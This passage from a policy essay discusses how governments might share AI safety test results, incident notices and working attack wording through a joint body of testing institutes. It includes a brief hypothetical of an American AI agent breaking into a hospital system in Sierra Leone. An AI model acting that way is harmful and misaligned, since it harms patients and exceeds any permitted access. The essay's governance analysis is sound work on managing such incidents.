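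A workable college for the Californian company might have CAISI and the AI Office as joint chairs. Japan's institute and the Korean ministry could be core members because each has knowledge that the chairs lack. The company would sign one access contract covering all of them instead of negotiating separately. If the US refused to take part, the others could still meet, but they would know much less about the company's unreleased models.

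### What the main governments want

The US sent its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to the Paris meeting but didn't sign. It prefers to deal directly with China and to make voluntary agreements with its own companies, such as the White House accord of September. Because most leading developers are based in the US, it gets early access to their models without an international body, and it has the least to gain from giving that access to others.

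China didn't sign either and isn't in the network of testing institutes. It seems willing to talk with the US about incidents and to lead a broad organisation of its own, but neither would require Chinese developers to open their models to foreign testers.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters in October that the AI Act is sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems, CNA reports. That may be true of the AI Office's powers over a company that sells in Europe, but the Act doesn't help the Office learn about an incident in Canberra.

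Japan wants governments to cooperate without adopting a single model of oversight. Takaichi told the Paris meeting that governments share the goal of safe frontier AI but may reach it in different ways. She wants more countries to use the Hiroshima Process and plans to share risk assessments through Japan's institute.

Countries without frontier developers have the clearest interest in wide sharing, because they depend on tests run by others. Finland, Norway and Bahrain signed in Paris. Canada is a slightly different case, since it is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere, an AI developer that signed the declaration, according to Global News. A government that wants an international body may still hesitate when that body criticises a company the government partly owns.

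### Small groups and wide membership

A small group can move faster and keep secrets better. If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five holders and 33% with 40. That difference is a good reason to share the wording of an attack that still works with only a small group.

But a small group misses problems. The Five Eyes could test Larkspur thoroughly in English and never notice the one in Japanese. They would also have trouble persuading other governments to act on a warning without sharing the evidence. One influential member can badly damage a small group, as the UK institute found when the White House intervened.

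Governments don't have to choose one size for everything. They could match the group to what they are sending:

| Information | Who should receive it | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of an attack that still works | The few authorities that need to test it | Every extra copy helps attackers |
| Notice that a model has a weakness, with advice | Every authority where the model is on offer | They can act without knowing the method |
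| Notice of an incident in progress | The affected country first, whatever groups it belongs to | It has the most to lose from a delay |
| Test methods and marking guides | The whole network | Small institutes can check and improve them |
| Scores after a fix | Everyone, through the Paris repository | The danger has mostly passed |

Governments will probably find the third row hardest, because the affected country might be a rival or might have no institute. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital system in Sierra Leone, the US might have no agreement for reporting it and might not know whom to call. Without joining anything, each country could deal with part of this now by publishing the name of one office that answers at all hours.
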